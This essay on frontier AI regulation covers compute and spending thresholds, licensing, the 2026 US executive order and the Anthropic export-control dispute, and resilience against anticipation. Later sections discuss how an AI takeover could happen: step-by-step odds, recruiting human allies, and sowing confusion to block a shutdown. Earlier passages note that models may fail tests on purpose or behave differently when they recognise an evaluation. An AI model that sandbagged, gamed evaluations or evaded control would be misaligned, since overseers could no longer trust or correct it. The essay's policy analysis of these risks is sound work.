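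The review had some of the best conditions an outside evaluator can hope for, including confidential material and a company that wanted an answer, but it still produced only a best guess. That might be enough for deciding whether to investigate a model further, but it is a weak basis for a rule for declaring models safe, especially since the main reassurance was limited capability, which will disappear as models improve.

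Accurate testing also conflicts with Postrel's wish for rules that people can plan around. A government that publishes its test gives developers fair notice, but it also lets them train a model to fail that test without removing the ability it measures. Keeping the questions secret makes cheating harder, but developers then can't be sure how the law will treat a model until someone has tested it. Schools handle this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam secret. AI testers could do much the same, though the models would improve every few months and might fail on purpose.

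### Covering the company instead of the model

Legislators could also apply the law to large developers instead of trying to single out dangerous models. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggesting triggers such as a company's spending on AI research and development.

This avoids the problem that Kaplan's disclosure created. Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on AI research and releases ten models, each trained with no more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Under SB 53 it has no duties, however large its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶. A law that applied to every company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research would cover this company. The company couldn't escape the law by training more efficiently, since it would probably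 spend the savings on the next model.

Spending is a better trigger than revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors and no revenue might have the most dangerous model in the world. Most of Sacks's startups would fall below a high spending threshold, and a company usually knows its research budget well in advance.

A spending threshold for big companies doesn't pick out particular firms, which is what Postrel objects to, because it names nobody and any company can move across it in either direction. It still looks less generic than a rule about operations. It also leaves small newcomers free to experiment, which most safety rules don't. A more serious objection is that a company's size is only loosely related to danger. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, or a developer publishes them, a few people with a rented computer can remove the model's safeguards for very little money.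 A law about large companies might make the original developer more careful, but it wouldn't apply to the people who remove the safeguards.

A law based on company size also wouldn't settle which of a company's models need attention. A large developer may have a spam filter, a translation system and a model that can plan cyberattacks. SB 53's safety frameworks already leave developers some choice about how to assess such dangers, and a law based on company size could extend that approach to all of a developer's models. This works well enough for a duty to publish and follow a plan, but a prohibition still has to specify which model the company may not build.

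### Numbers on a schedule

A fixed numerical threshold soon stops matching the danger, but if officials can change it whenever they like, a developer starting a six-month project can't tell what the law will require by the end. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a related dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act too soon and leave people unprotected if they wait.

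Legislators could make the adjustment automatic. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. By their median forecasts, this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a model could lose coverage without becoming any less dangerous. Suppose the largest run took 10²⁷ operations and your model took 3 × 10²⁶, so the law covers it. If a rival then completes a run of 10²⁸, the threshold rises to 10²⁷ and your model is no longer covered.

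That threshold rises over time, whereas the arithmetic on efficiency implies that a threshold should fall. The right direction depends on the threshold's purpose, which lawmakers leave undecided when they say only that it should "keep up with technology." A rising threshold gives early notice of new abilities by covering the largest and newest models, without burdening developers of older or smaller ones. Keeping a known ability, such as help with a pathogen, out of the wrong hands requires a falling threshold, because training a model with that ability takes less compute every year.

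The threshold could fall by a published formula, such as division by six every January, so that everyone would know it years in advance. But if efficiency improved only threefold a year, after three years the threshold would be eight times lower than it should be, and the law would apply to many harmless projects. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the threshold would be nearly five times too high after the same period. Governments adjust tax brackets to measured inflation, and an agency could likewise adjust the threshold to a published yearly estimate of training efficiency. However, statisticians can check prices in shops, while much of the evidence about training methods is secret and belongs to the companies that the threshold would bind.

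Scheduled review allows for more judgment. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold itself. Developers could plan much more easily if reviews happened on fixed dates and used published criteria, and if changes applied only to training that began after a notice period.

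Giving developers notice of changes makes the threshold less accurate. If officials measure efficiency once a year and give a year's notice of any change, the threshold in force will always be based on evidence between one and two years old. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, it will be too high by a factor of between 6 and 36. Reviews every six months with three months' notice would cut that factor to between about 1.6 and 3.8. A frontier training project can take several months, so developers would still know the rule for most of it. That seems a reasonable compromise, provided the law limits how far officials can move the threshold at one time.

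How much error is tolerable in a threshold depends on the duty it triggers. If developers who cross it only have to run some tests and report the results, legislators can set it low, accept that most of the models it covers will be harmless, and use the tests to find the few that need more attention. A ban needs a more accurate threshold, because one set six times too high allows the ability it was supposed to stop, and one set six times too low ends research that endangered nobody. California's threshold may soon carry heavier duties than it did when legislators chose it, since the state has released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

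## Whether a permit system can remain a system of rules

If officials examine each powerful model before its developer releases it, legislators don't have to describe every dangerous model in advance, and the officials can consider evidence that nobody thought to put in a statute. Licensing therefore seems to avoid the trouble with thresholds, but the freedom to consider any evidence also lets officials refuse a license for almost any reason.

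### The case for asking first

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing for advanced AI models. As Lawfare explained, developers would have to register with a government body and follow certain practices while training and deploying a model, instead of facing regulation only after deployment.

The main argument concerns timing, since fines and damages come after a disaster. Governments already require permission before anyone flies passengers, sells a new drug or runs a reactor, because the first serious mistake may kill a lot of people. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that American governments usually act only after such a mistake. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, exists because two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think that waiting for an equivalent accident with AI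 may be too late. (Scher works for MIRI, the group behind the draft ban on large training runs.)

Some supporters would require permission to train a model as well as to release it, because someone can steal a model before its release, and a developer's own staff may use it for months before customers do. Builders of experimental aircraft already need a special certificate to test them, and American laboratories that keep certain dangerous germs must register with the government and accept inspections.

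A permit also lets an authority respond to what it finds. Suppose a developer shows that its model refuses requests for help with a pathogen. A good reviewer might ask what happens when someone splits the request into twenty innocent-looking questions, or asks in Hungarian. Legislators writing a statute two years earlier couldn't have listed every such question. Under the approach Mark and Scher describe, the developer must make a "safety case," an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough, and the authority can probe its weak points.

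Even in 2023, leading supporters of licensing thought it was justified only for the most dangerous work and warned that it might be too burdensome for the models of that time. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) urged governments to consider licensing seriously but listed groundwork they should do before applying it to frontier models.

### A haircut, a workshop and a missing exam

Postrel's best example of a bad permit is the one New York required of Vidal Sassoon, the British hairdresser whose precision cuts had freed women from perms and hairspray. When he moved there in 1966, he had to pass a state test in finger waving, reverse pincurling and other techniques that, he said, nobody had used since Gloria Swanson was in silent movies. He refused to take it. The head of the state's cosmetology department complained about "damn foreigners" and said that in Britain you couldn't tell the boys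 from the girls. Sassoon eventually got the regulators to promise to change the test.

Her other example comes from Hernando de Soto, whose researchers found that opening a small garment workshop legally in Peru took 289 days, 11 permits and $1,231, which was 32 times the monthly minimum living wage. Postrel recounts in Reason that many poor Peruvians worked illegally instead, and that their businesses accounted for about half of the country's employment. They could still make clothes without the permits, but they couldn't rely on the law to enforce their contracts.

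Official discretion wasn't the main problem in either story. Sassoon knew exactly what the test required and could presumably have passed it after some practice with pincurls. The test was bad because it prescribed a style of hairdressing. An AI license could have the same flaw if it required a particular safety technique. For instance, if a developer had to show that its model reasons in readable English, a company with a better way to monitor models might fail.

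For Helen Toner, the problem was instead that nobody knew what to put in the test. In the summer of 2023, two Washington research groups held workshops on frontier AI with supporters and skeptics of regulation. In their account of the lessons, Toner and Fist listed licenses to train frontier models among the ideas that would be "difficult to implement in regulation at present." Developers had no mature safety practices for a license to require, and agencies had too few people who understood the technology. Burdensome rules would also encourage developers to build systems just outside the law's scope, much as some people split large bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

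Toner and Fist preferred to start with a registry. Developers would report how they had trained and tested a large model before anyone could legally sell it, and the agency running the registry would gain expertise.

Their point about expertise is weaker now. Tillipman (2026) reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 model assessments, including some of unreleased models. The government has plenty of practice at examining models, but that doesn't mean it knows what standard they should have to meet.

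### General conditions and official consent

Hayek, whose knowledge problem underlies Postrel's first criterion, didn't reject all permits. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he accepted that the law might reserve some occupations for people with certain qualifications, provided that anyone who had them could enforce a claim to the permit. He objected to permits that depend on circumstances an official has to assess, such as whether a town needs another business of that kind. Driving examiners don't consider whether the roads have room for another driver, but many American states still require proof of need for new hospitals. Someone who wants to open a hospital must persuade officials that the area needs it, and existing hospitals can argue that it doesn't.

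Hayek also thought that laws against fraud could replace most occupational licenses, because customers can choose for themselves if nobody lies to them. Fraud laws work well enough for hairdressers, but they don't protect strangers who never chose the product.

His distinction gives a four-part test. The authority must publish its conditions, because nobody can claim to have met secret ones. Anyone who meets them must have a right to the permit. Officials must answer by a deadline, because otherwise they could refuse by never deciding. A court must be able to review refusals, since the right is worth very little without that review.

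American judges developed a similar list in free speech cases. Mark and Scher explain that a law requiring a permit for speech generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and that the government must justify any refusal. One of the cases they cite involved Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister whom police in Birmingham, Alabama, arrested for leading a civil rights march without a permit. The city's commissioners could refuse a permit whenever they thought "decency" or "convenience" required it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1969. Courts haven't settled how far AI models count as speech, but the reasons for the safeguards apply to anyone who needs an official's consent.

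The burden of proof matters a good deal. If a developer has to prove that a model is safe, officials can always ask for one more study, and a right to a license "once the model is safe" means little. The drug regulator who halted sales of breast implants in 1992 relied on such a burden. If officials have to prove danger, they will sometimes have to approve a model that worries them.

A permit could pass all four parts and still be a bad one, as the hairdressing test shows, because its conditions also have to concern harm to other people. But the four parts are enough to tell whether applicants face a rule or somebody's opinion.

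### Washington from June to November 2026

The federal government had a good reason to want an early look at new models. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials had to plan for models that can find unknown software flaws and carry out complex attacks "with minimal human input" (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). If the government sees such a model a month before criminals do, it can use that month to repair its own systems.

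President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a way to do this. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models." Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners," which the government helps choose. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

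A test for permits doesn't apply to a voluntary program, but Tillipman doubts that the program will stay voluntary. Agencies that buy AI can favor companies that have gone through the process, and an advantage in bidding can later become a requirement. A federal security program for cloud services began as guidance and became a requirement in this way. Suppliers may also have to make their subcontractors comply, so the pressure can reach companies that never deal with the government.

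If participation becomes necessary, the order meets none of the four conditions. A developer can't look up whether its model is covered. David Sacks said the order was meant only for models with a big jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, but its text doesn't say this. The 30-day limit applies to how early the government gets access, while officials have no deadline for classifying a model or agreeing on partners. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) adds that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long "early" access can last, so a model might never reach the public.

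Some of the secrecy makes sense, because a published hacking test would be easy to game and would show attackers what the NSA worries about. Tillipman accepts secret test questions but would have CAISI publish the standard and let the NSA add classified details in an annex. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, views the order more favorably, arguing that any workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark like this one.

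The government stopped relying on voluntary cooperation on Friday, June 12, when Anthropic received an export-control order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. The order covered even the company's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was a "jailbreak," a way around a model's safeguards, that someone had found in Fable. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find.

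Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays an administration official's account to Axios. The government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the national security agencies had hardened their own systems, perhaps in the next few weeks. If Fable could help amateurs break into those systems, going without it for a few weeks would be a small sacrifice. But the condition depended on the government's readiness, so Anthropic could do nothing to satisfy it. Hayek objected to the same sort of condition in permits that depend on local need.

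The legal basis was also weak. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a strained fit, partly because in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so Anthropic would have struggled to challenge the order except on constitutional grounds.

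Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick also spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Almost any demand could fall under that description. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says the conditions "read as the price of getting back online." They were negotiated with one company, so other developers can't learn from them how to avoid the same treatment.

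On June 26, without being ordered to, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked it to limit the release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news," and cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on July 8. Twelve days is very quick for a government decision, but OpenAI couldn't have known on June 26 how long it would take, and it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

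Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such interventions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. A twelve-day delay would hardly do that, but a wait of unknown length is more harmful, because a company can't promise customers a model without knowing whether the release will take two weeks or six months. Dean Ball complained in his June post for the Foundation for American Innovation that nobody, including the administration, "knows what the requirements are to get licensed."

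Companies had to study officials instead. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the situation in mid-June. Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had handled Amazon's complaint about Anthropic's safety, although he didn't directly oversee AI testing. The national cyber director thought the Treasury had become too involved.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but didn't publish it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration was still withholding the details in early November. Even if the framework contains clear conditions and sensible deadlines, and the companies that helped design it know what they are, those companies' future competitors don't.

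Critics who disagree about licensing have made much the same complaint. The left-leaning Center for American Progress thinks a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, but warns that a secret system could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with disclosure and access to the courts. The free-market James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing at CAISI because it expects any regulatory choke point to become "a tool of political power." Transformer thinks dangerous models probably do need government oversight, but called the June system the worst version of licensing. Anthropic itself wants a statute that lets officials block unsafe releases.

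Defenders of the administration can fairly answer that Congress had passed no such statute and that Mythos arrived before anyone had written rules for it. Governments have to improvise in emergencies, but that excuses the June order much better than it excuses keeping a finished framework secret in November.

### Keeping newcomers out

Licenses usually reduce the number of people who enter a trade. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, compared American occupations across state borders and found that licensing cut the number of workers by 17 to 27 percent on average. Whether the public benefits depends on the danger. Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that when states let nurse practitioners work with less supervision, the price of a child's checkup fell and infant deaths did not rise. But Mark Anderson and colleagues found that fewer mothers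 died when states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century.

Drug licensing shows a similar tradeoff on a larger scale. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) calculated that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year then fell by more than half. Other economists have replied that the decline started before 1962 and also happened abroad, so the law probably caused only part of it.

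Nuclear power is the example AI developers should fear most. NuScale, an American startup with a design for a small reactor, spent more than $500 million preparing its application for federal certification. It applied at the end of 2016 and was certified in January 2023. It could afford this because Fluor, a large engineering company, paid much of the bill. Reactors are expensive for many other reasons, but a startup without such a backer could never have finished the application.

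AI companies have faced nothing like this so far. A 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company selling high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, might spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality-management system and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. That is a lot for a ten-person startup but almost nothing for a frontier developer. A $5 million safety review would add 1 percent to the cost of a $500 million training project but 25 percent to that of a $20 million one. Fees alone would therefore keep out few newcomers if only the most expensive projects needed a license.

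China offers some evidence on market entry under a permit system. Companies there must undergo a security assessment and register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public. The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and Chinese companies have gone on to build the best open models in the world, so a permit system can evidently coexist with fierce competition. But the Chinese rules also require a model's output to uphold "core socialist values," which is the sort of extra condition that worries the James Madison Institute.

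In the United States, secrecy may do more than fees to protect established companies. Just Security cites a law firm's advice to approach the agencies "proactively" in the hope of becoming a trusted partner. OpenAI and Google have staff in Washington who can do that. A startup with a safer model but no lobbyists would do much better if the agencies published their exam.

### A license that Congress could write today

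Only Congress could create a proper license. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear authorization from Congress before deciding questions of major economic importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that no existing law gives an agency that authority over frontier models.

The agency would then have to write its conditions, and the ordinary procedure is slow. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version 90 more. Getting permission to collect the necessary information from companies can take up to 208 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this, because models would change before the agency finished. But public comment lets small companies and outside critics find out about a bad condition before it takes effect. A fixed 30-day comment period would preserve most of that benefit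 without much delay.

Congress already knows how to write a deadline, a right to a permit and a right to appeal. It could also specify some useful conditions now. It could require a developer to protect its weights to a stated security standard, which Toner and Fist considered the requirement closest to being ready. It could require the developer to run certain tests with a stated token budget, admit outside evaluators, and show that it can withdraw the model quickly. An applicant can prove that it has met each of these conditions, and a court can check. Most of them would be reasonable to require of anyone whose product might endanger strangers.

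Such a license would certify that the developer had taken the listed precautions, but the model could still be dangerous. Nobody yet knows how to write a condition that separates safe models from unsafe ones, because tests of dangerous abilities are too unreliable. Fable's jailbreak illustrates the difficulty. A rule that no jailbreak may work on a licensed model would be clear, but Anthropic suspects no developer could meet it, and said that applying that standard would halt all new frontier releases. If the law instead requires safeguards that work "well enough," an official has to decide what is enough.

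One compromise is to treat silence as consent. Large American companies that want to merge must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and officials who want to stop the merger have to go to court. Under a similar AI law, a developer would file its test results and wait 30 days. It could then release the model unless the government persuaded a judge that the model would give substantially more help with a mass-casualty weapon, or an attack on vital infrastructure, than models already available. The judge could hear classified evidence in private but would publish as much of the reasoning as possible. "Substantially" is vague, but later developers could learn from each decision what it meant.

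American drug law worked somewhat like this before 1962. A company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 a reviewer named Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Her persistence saved many American children, but a less careful reviewer could just as easily have delayed a harmless drug indefinitely. An AI law could allow one extension and make the government go to court for any more.

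Strict deadlines have costs too. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency's own analysts disputed this. Supporters of licensing would also object that the evidence is unclear for the most worrying models, which would go on sale by default. To keep them off the market, Congress would have to make developers prove safety, and then the hardest decisions would again depend on an official's judgment. Congress can write a rule-bound license today for precautions and demonstrable dangers, but not yet one that reliably keeps unsafe models off the market.

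Under the compromise, the Commerce Department could still have sought an emergency order against Fable in June. But it would have had to show a judge that the jailbreak gave attackers something they couldn't already get from other models, which Anthropic disputed.

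## Whether mistakes can be corrected after they happen

A law that lets a developer release a model unless the government objects in time will let some dangerous models through. That may be acceptable if people can notice the damage, repair it and tighten the law before the next release. In defending trial and error, Postrel assumes that they usually can. Trial and error works badly when an error is so large that nobody can learn from it.

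### Anticipation and resilience

Postrel's discussion of risk draws on Aaron Wildavsky, a Berkeley political scientist whose 1988 book *Searching for Safety* compares two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do any damage. Resilience is the ability to cope with dangers once they have appeared, and to recover from them. Banning a drug is an example of anticipation, while an industry that can invent new drugs for new diseases makes a society more resilient.

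Postrel's *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (Forbes ASAP, 1997) applies the contrast in its title to Boston and Silicon Valley. Bostonians can buy boots because they know winter is coming, but Californians don't know when an earthquake will strike, so they need general skills, spare resources and people who will help them. She grants that anticipation is good at eliminating known risks, but thinks it fails when the world changes quickly and unexpectedly.

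Wildavsky mainly argued that precautions use up the resources people need for dangers they didn't foresee. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote just after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error. The steam engine would never have met that demand. Early versions of most things are unreliable, and people improve them by using them and finding the faults.

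He also thought that richer societies are safer because they have more resources for recovering from disasters. The essay *Carrying the Fire* quotes his example of two earthquakes. One in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed far more. But Los Angeles had building codes that required engineers to plan for earthquakes, so some of its residents' safety came from anticipation.

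Wildavsky preferred anticipation to resilience when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990). If they have only the prediction or only the remedy, he still leaned toward resilience, because precautions might do more harm than good. In the 1979 letter, he wanted governments to guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and respond to the rest as they came. He added that he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed about to dominate the energy industry, since a country with several energy sources can cope when one fails. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. People would then have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover."

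The theory depends on failures staying small and separate. Wildavsky argued that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail, as companies do in a market. Short quotes him as writing that "one must sample the unknown in small doses." Wildavsky also accepted that backups help only if they fail independently of one another. Short calls this caveat critical, because closely linked systems can fail in ways nobody calculated. A developer that puts one model into millions of computers isn't sampling in small doses, because every copy has the same flaws. Short also objects that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society but paid little attention to who got which. This matters when an experiment could kill people who had no part in it.

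Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety* in the Cato Journal, suggested that anticipation suits familiar technologies whose accidents aren't catastrophic, and that resilience suits unfamiliar ones. Frontier AI fits this scheme badly because it is unfamiliar and its accidents may be catastrophic, so people might be unable to predict a disaster or recover from it.

### Ball's case against a sudden takeover

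Few people would object to preventing harms that nobody could recover from, but people disagree about whether an AI system could cause one. Much of that disagreement is about facts, as Dean Ball's 2026 essay *2023* illustrates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of stopping AI development, has suggested that a superintelligent AI could invent molecular nanoengineering, the construction of machines from individual molecules, and use it to take over the world. Ball writes that he too would support banning AI development if he thought an AI might invent this technology overnight from what people know today.

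Ball expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, but he argues that intelligence isn't knowledge. Aristotle was surely cleverer than Ball, yet Ball is confident he would beat Aristotle on a physics test. Ball also imagines Aristotle raising a baby with an IQ of 1,000 in ancient Greece. He doubts that the child would invent all of modern science, because most of what is interesting about the universe doesn't follow from first principles.

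People have to observe what happens in complex systems, which takes time. Ball imagines an AI with a map of a dry, mountainous planet where rain is about to fall. He thinks no computation could determine exactly where every river and lake will be in 50 years any faster than the water will get there. Cells, animals and economies can be just as hard to predict. People come to understand them better by running experiments and starting companies, and no amount of intelligence makes this unnecessary.

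Some knowledge also exists only inside organizations. No single employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, knows everything involved in making its chips, and nobody could write it all down. An AI trying to run the world would therefore face Hayek's knowledge problem, as an official would.

Ball concludes that an AI that tried to take over would fail, even without any special safeguards. It would need capital, secrets that people deliberately hide, and success with systems it couldn't fully predict, and it would run into many procedures that humans oversee. He thinks these obstacles would stop it in combination, though no single one would be enough.

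### Takeover without omniscience

The chance of completing many steps is small only if the steps are hard. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, and one failure ends the attempt. An AI with a 50 percent chance at each step would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, while one with a 90 percent chance at each step would succeed about 35 percent of the time. Its odds would improve if it could fail unnoticed and try again.

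A reader replying to Ball's essay argued that the steps may not be very hard. Predicting the course of every river is much harder than running an economy, which people manage without that foresight. If AI systems could do every job, with billions of robots for the physical work, they could get by without people. The reader mentioned AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over through ordinary politics, industrial expansion and biological weapons. Another reader compared such an AI to a human dictator who is much better at manipulating people, since dictators have taken over large countries without inventing any new science.

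Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and an ordinary person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk for the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

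These are one expert's judgments, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them or Ball's confidence against. Recent evidence has shifted somewhat against Ball. AI systems have lately solved several famous mathematical problems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027.

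Mathematics alone doesn't refute Ball, because a proof needs no laboratory. But AI research doesn't need much of one either, because its experiments run on computers. An AI can run many of them at once and learn from the results. Ball has also promoted automated laboratories that could run thousands of scientific experiments in parallel, which would ease the bottleneck he relies on. His point may hold up better in the physical world. Patel asked Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, why an intelligence explosion might not have happened by 2036. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* reports that Millidge cited a lasting gap between simulation and reality.

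Christiano also doubts that governments could recover control once they began to lose it. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes his warning that an AI could "recruit human allies" and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company. Resilience depends on people seeing what went wrong and agreeing on a response, and such an AI would try to prevent both.

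Ball's argument works well against the idea of overnight nanoengineering but is much weaker against an AI that takes a year, learns as it goes and gets people to help. His condition for supporting a ban, an almost instant leap, also seems stricter than necessary, because a slower disaster could be just as irreversible if governments responded even more slowly.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

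Ball thinks the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would largely agree with him. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to change how they work. They want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks, and they oppose restricting powerful models to a few organizations. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they make everyone depend on a few companies, so one company's failure affects everybody. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on email filters and other protections outside the model.

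Narayanan and Kapoor do favor some rules. After a sudden stock market crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. They think regulators should act the same way when people start using AI for something highly consequential.

This autumn's cyberattacks give their view some support. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had noticed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said AI had made attacks faster and cheaper but had not introduced new kinds, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

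Repairs are falling behind, however. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a review of the software flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 as fixed and listed 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. Hurried repairs can also cause failures. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026), the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws.

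Computers are relatively easy to repair because their owners can often restore them from backups. Recovering from an engineered biological virus would be much harder. Scientists might design a vaccine within days, but companies would still need months to test, make and distribute it, and many people could die in the meantime. The survivors might well become better at stopping epidemics. Wildavsky could count that as resilience, but the people who died would not benefit from it.

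Governments also have to prepare for recovery before they need it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a strategy from the research organization RAND, which wants the United States to spend money now to keep its options open. The spending would cover measures such as plans for responding to crises and technology for verifying international agreements. A dynamist could support nearly all of these measures because they restrict nobody's experiments. But they take years to develop, and Christiano's estimates suggest that governments may not have that long. A temporary limit could give them more time.

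### The cost of a limit that never ends

A limit can also be a mistake that people fail to correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a class of AI models deprives society of 1 unit of benefit, and that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the limit becomes permanent, causing an additional loss of 100. This adds 5 to the expected loss of 1 from the delay, for a total of 6, so the limit has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points.

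Someone who believes that a takeover requires ten steps, each with even odds, would reject this limit. The total risk would then be about 0.1 percentage points, so eliminating all of it would gain only about 1 unit, while the limit gives up 6. Someone who accepts Christiano's figure of about 10 percent would support the limit if it eliminated more than 6 percent of the risk. These two people could disagree about the limit even if they valued safety equally.

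Other numbers would change the result enormously. If the catastrophe is human extinction, 1,000 may be far too low a value for its harm. At a million, the limit is justified if it reduces the risk by 0.0006 points, but so is a precaution against almost any imaginable disaster. Wildavsky warned that the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have. The harm from a permanent limit could also be far greater than 100, for instance if it prevents AI from curing diseases it otherwise would. If that harm is 1,000 and the catastrophe is still valued at 1,000, the break-even point rises to 5.1 points.

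### Limits that ended and one that lasted

Biologists once imposed a limit on their own research and later lifted most of it. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus might infect people. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards that matched the danger. The National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that still prohibited a few experiments. For the rest, they required stricter laboratories as the risk increased, and in many cases they also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

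Researchers then tested one of the fears by putting DNA from a mouse tumor virus into bacteria in a high-security laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The institutes began relaxing their guidelines in the late 1970s, and within a few years most recombinant DNA work needed no special approval.

This went well partly because the scientists who had asked for the moratorium wanted to get back to work, and the safeguards let them collect evidence without much danger. The bacteria also couldn't recognize an experiment and change their behavior in response. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in his lectures that AI systems can recognize a test and already adjust their behavior to suit the evaluator. A reassuring test result therefore gives legislators less reason to relax a limit on AI than the mouse experiments gave biologists to relax theirs.

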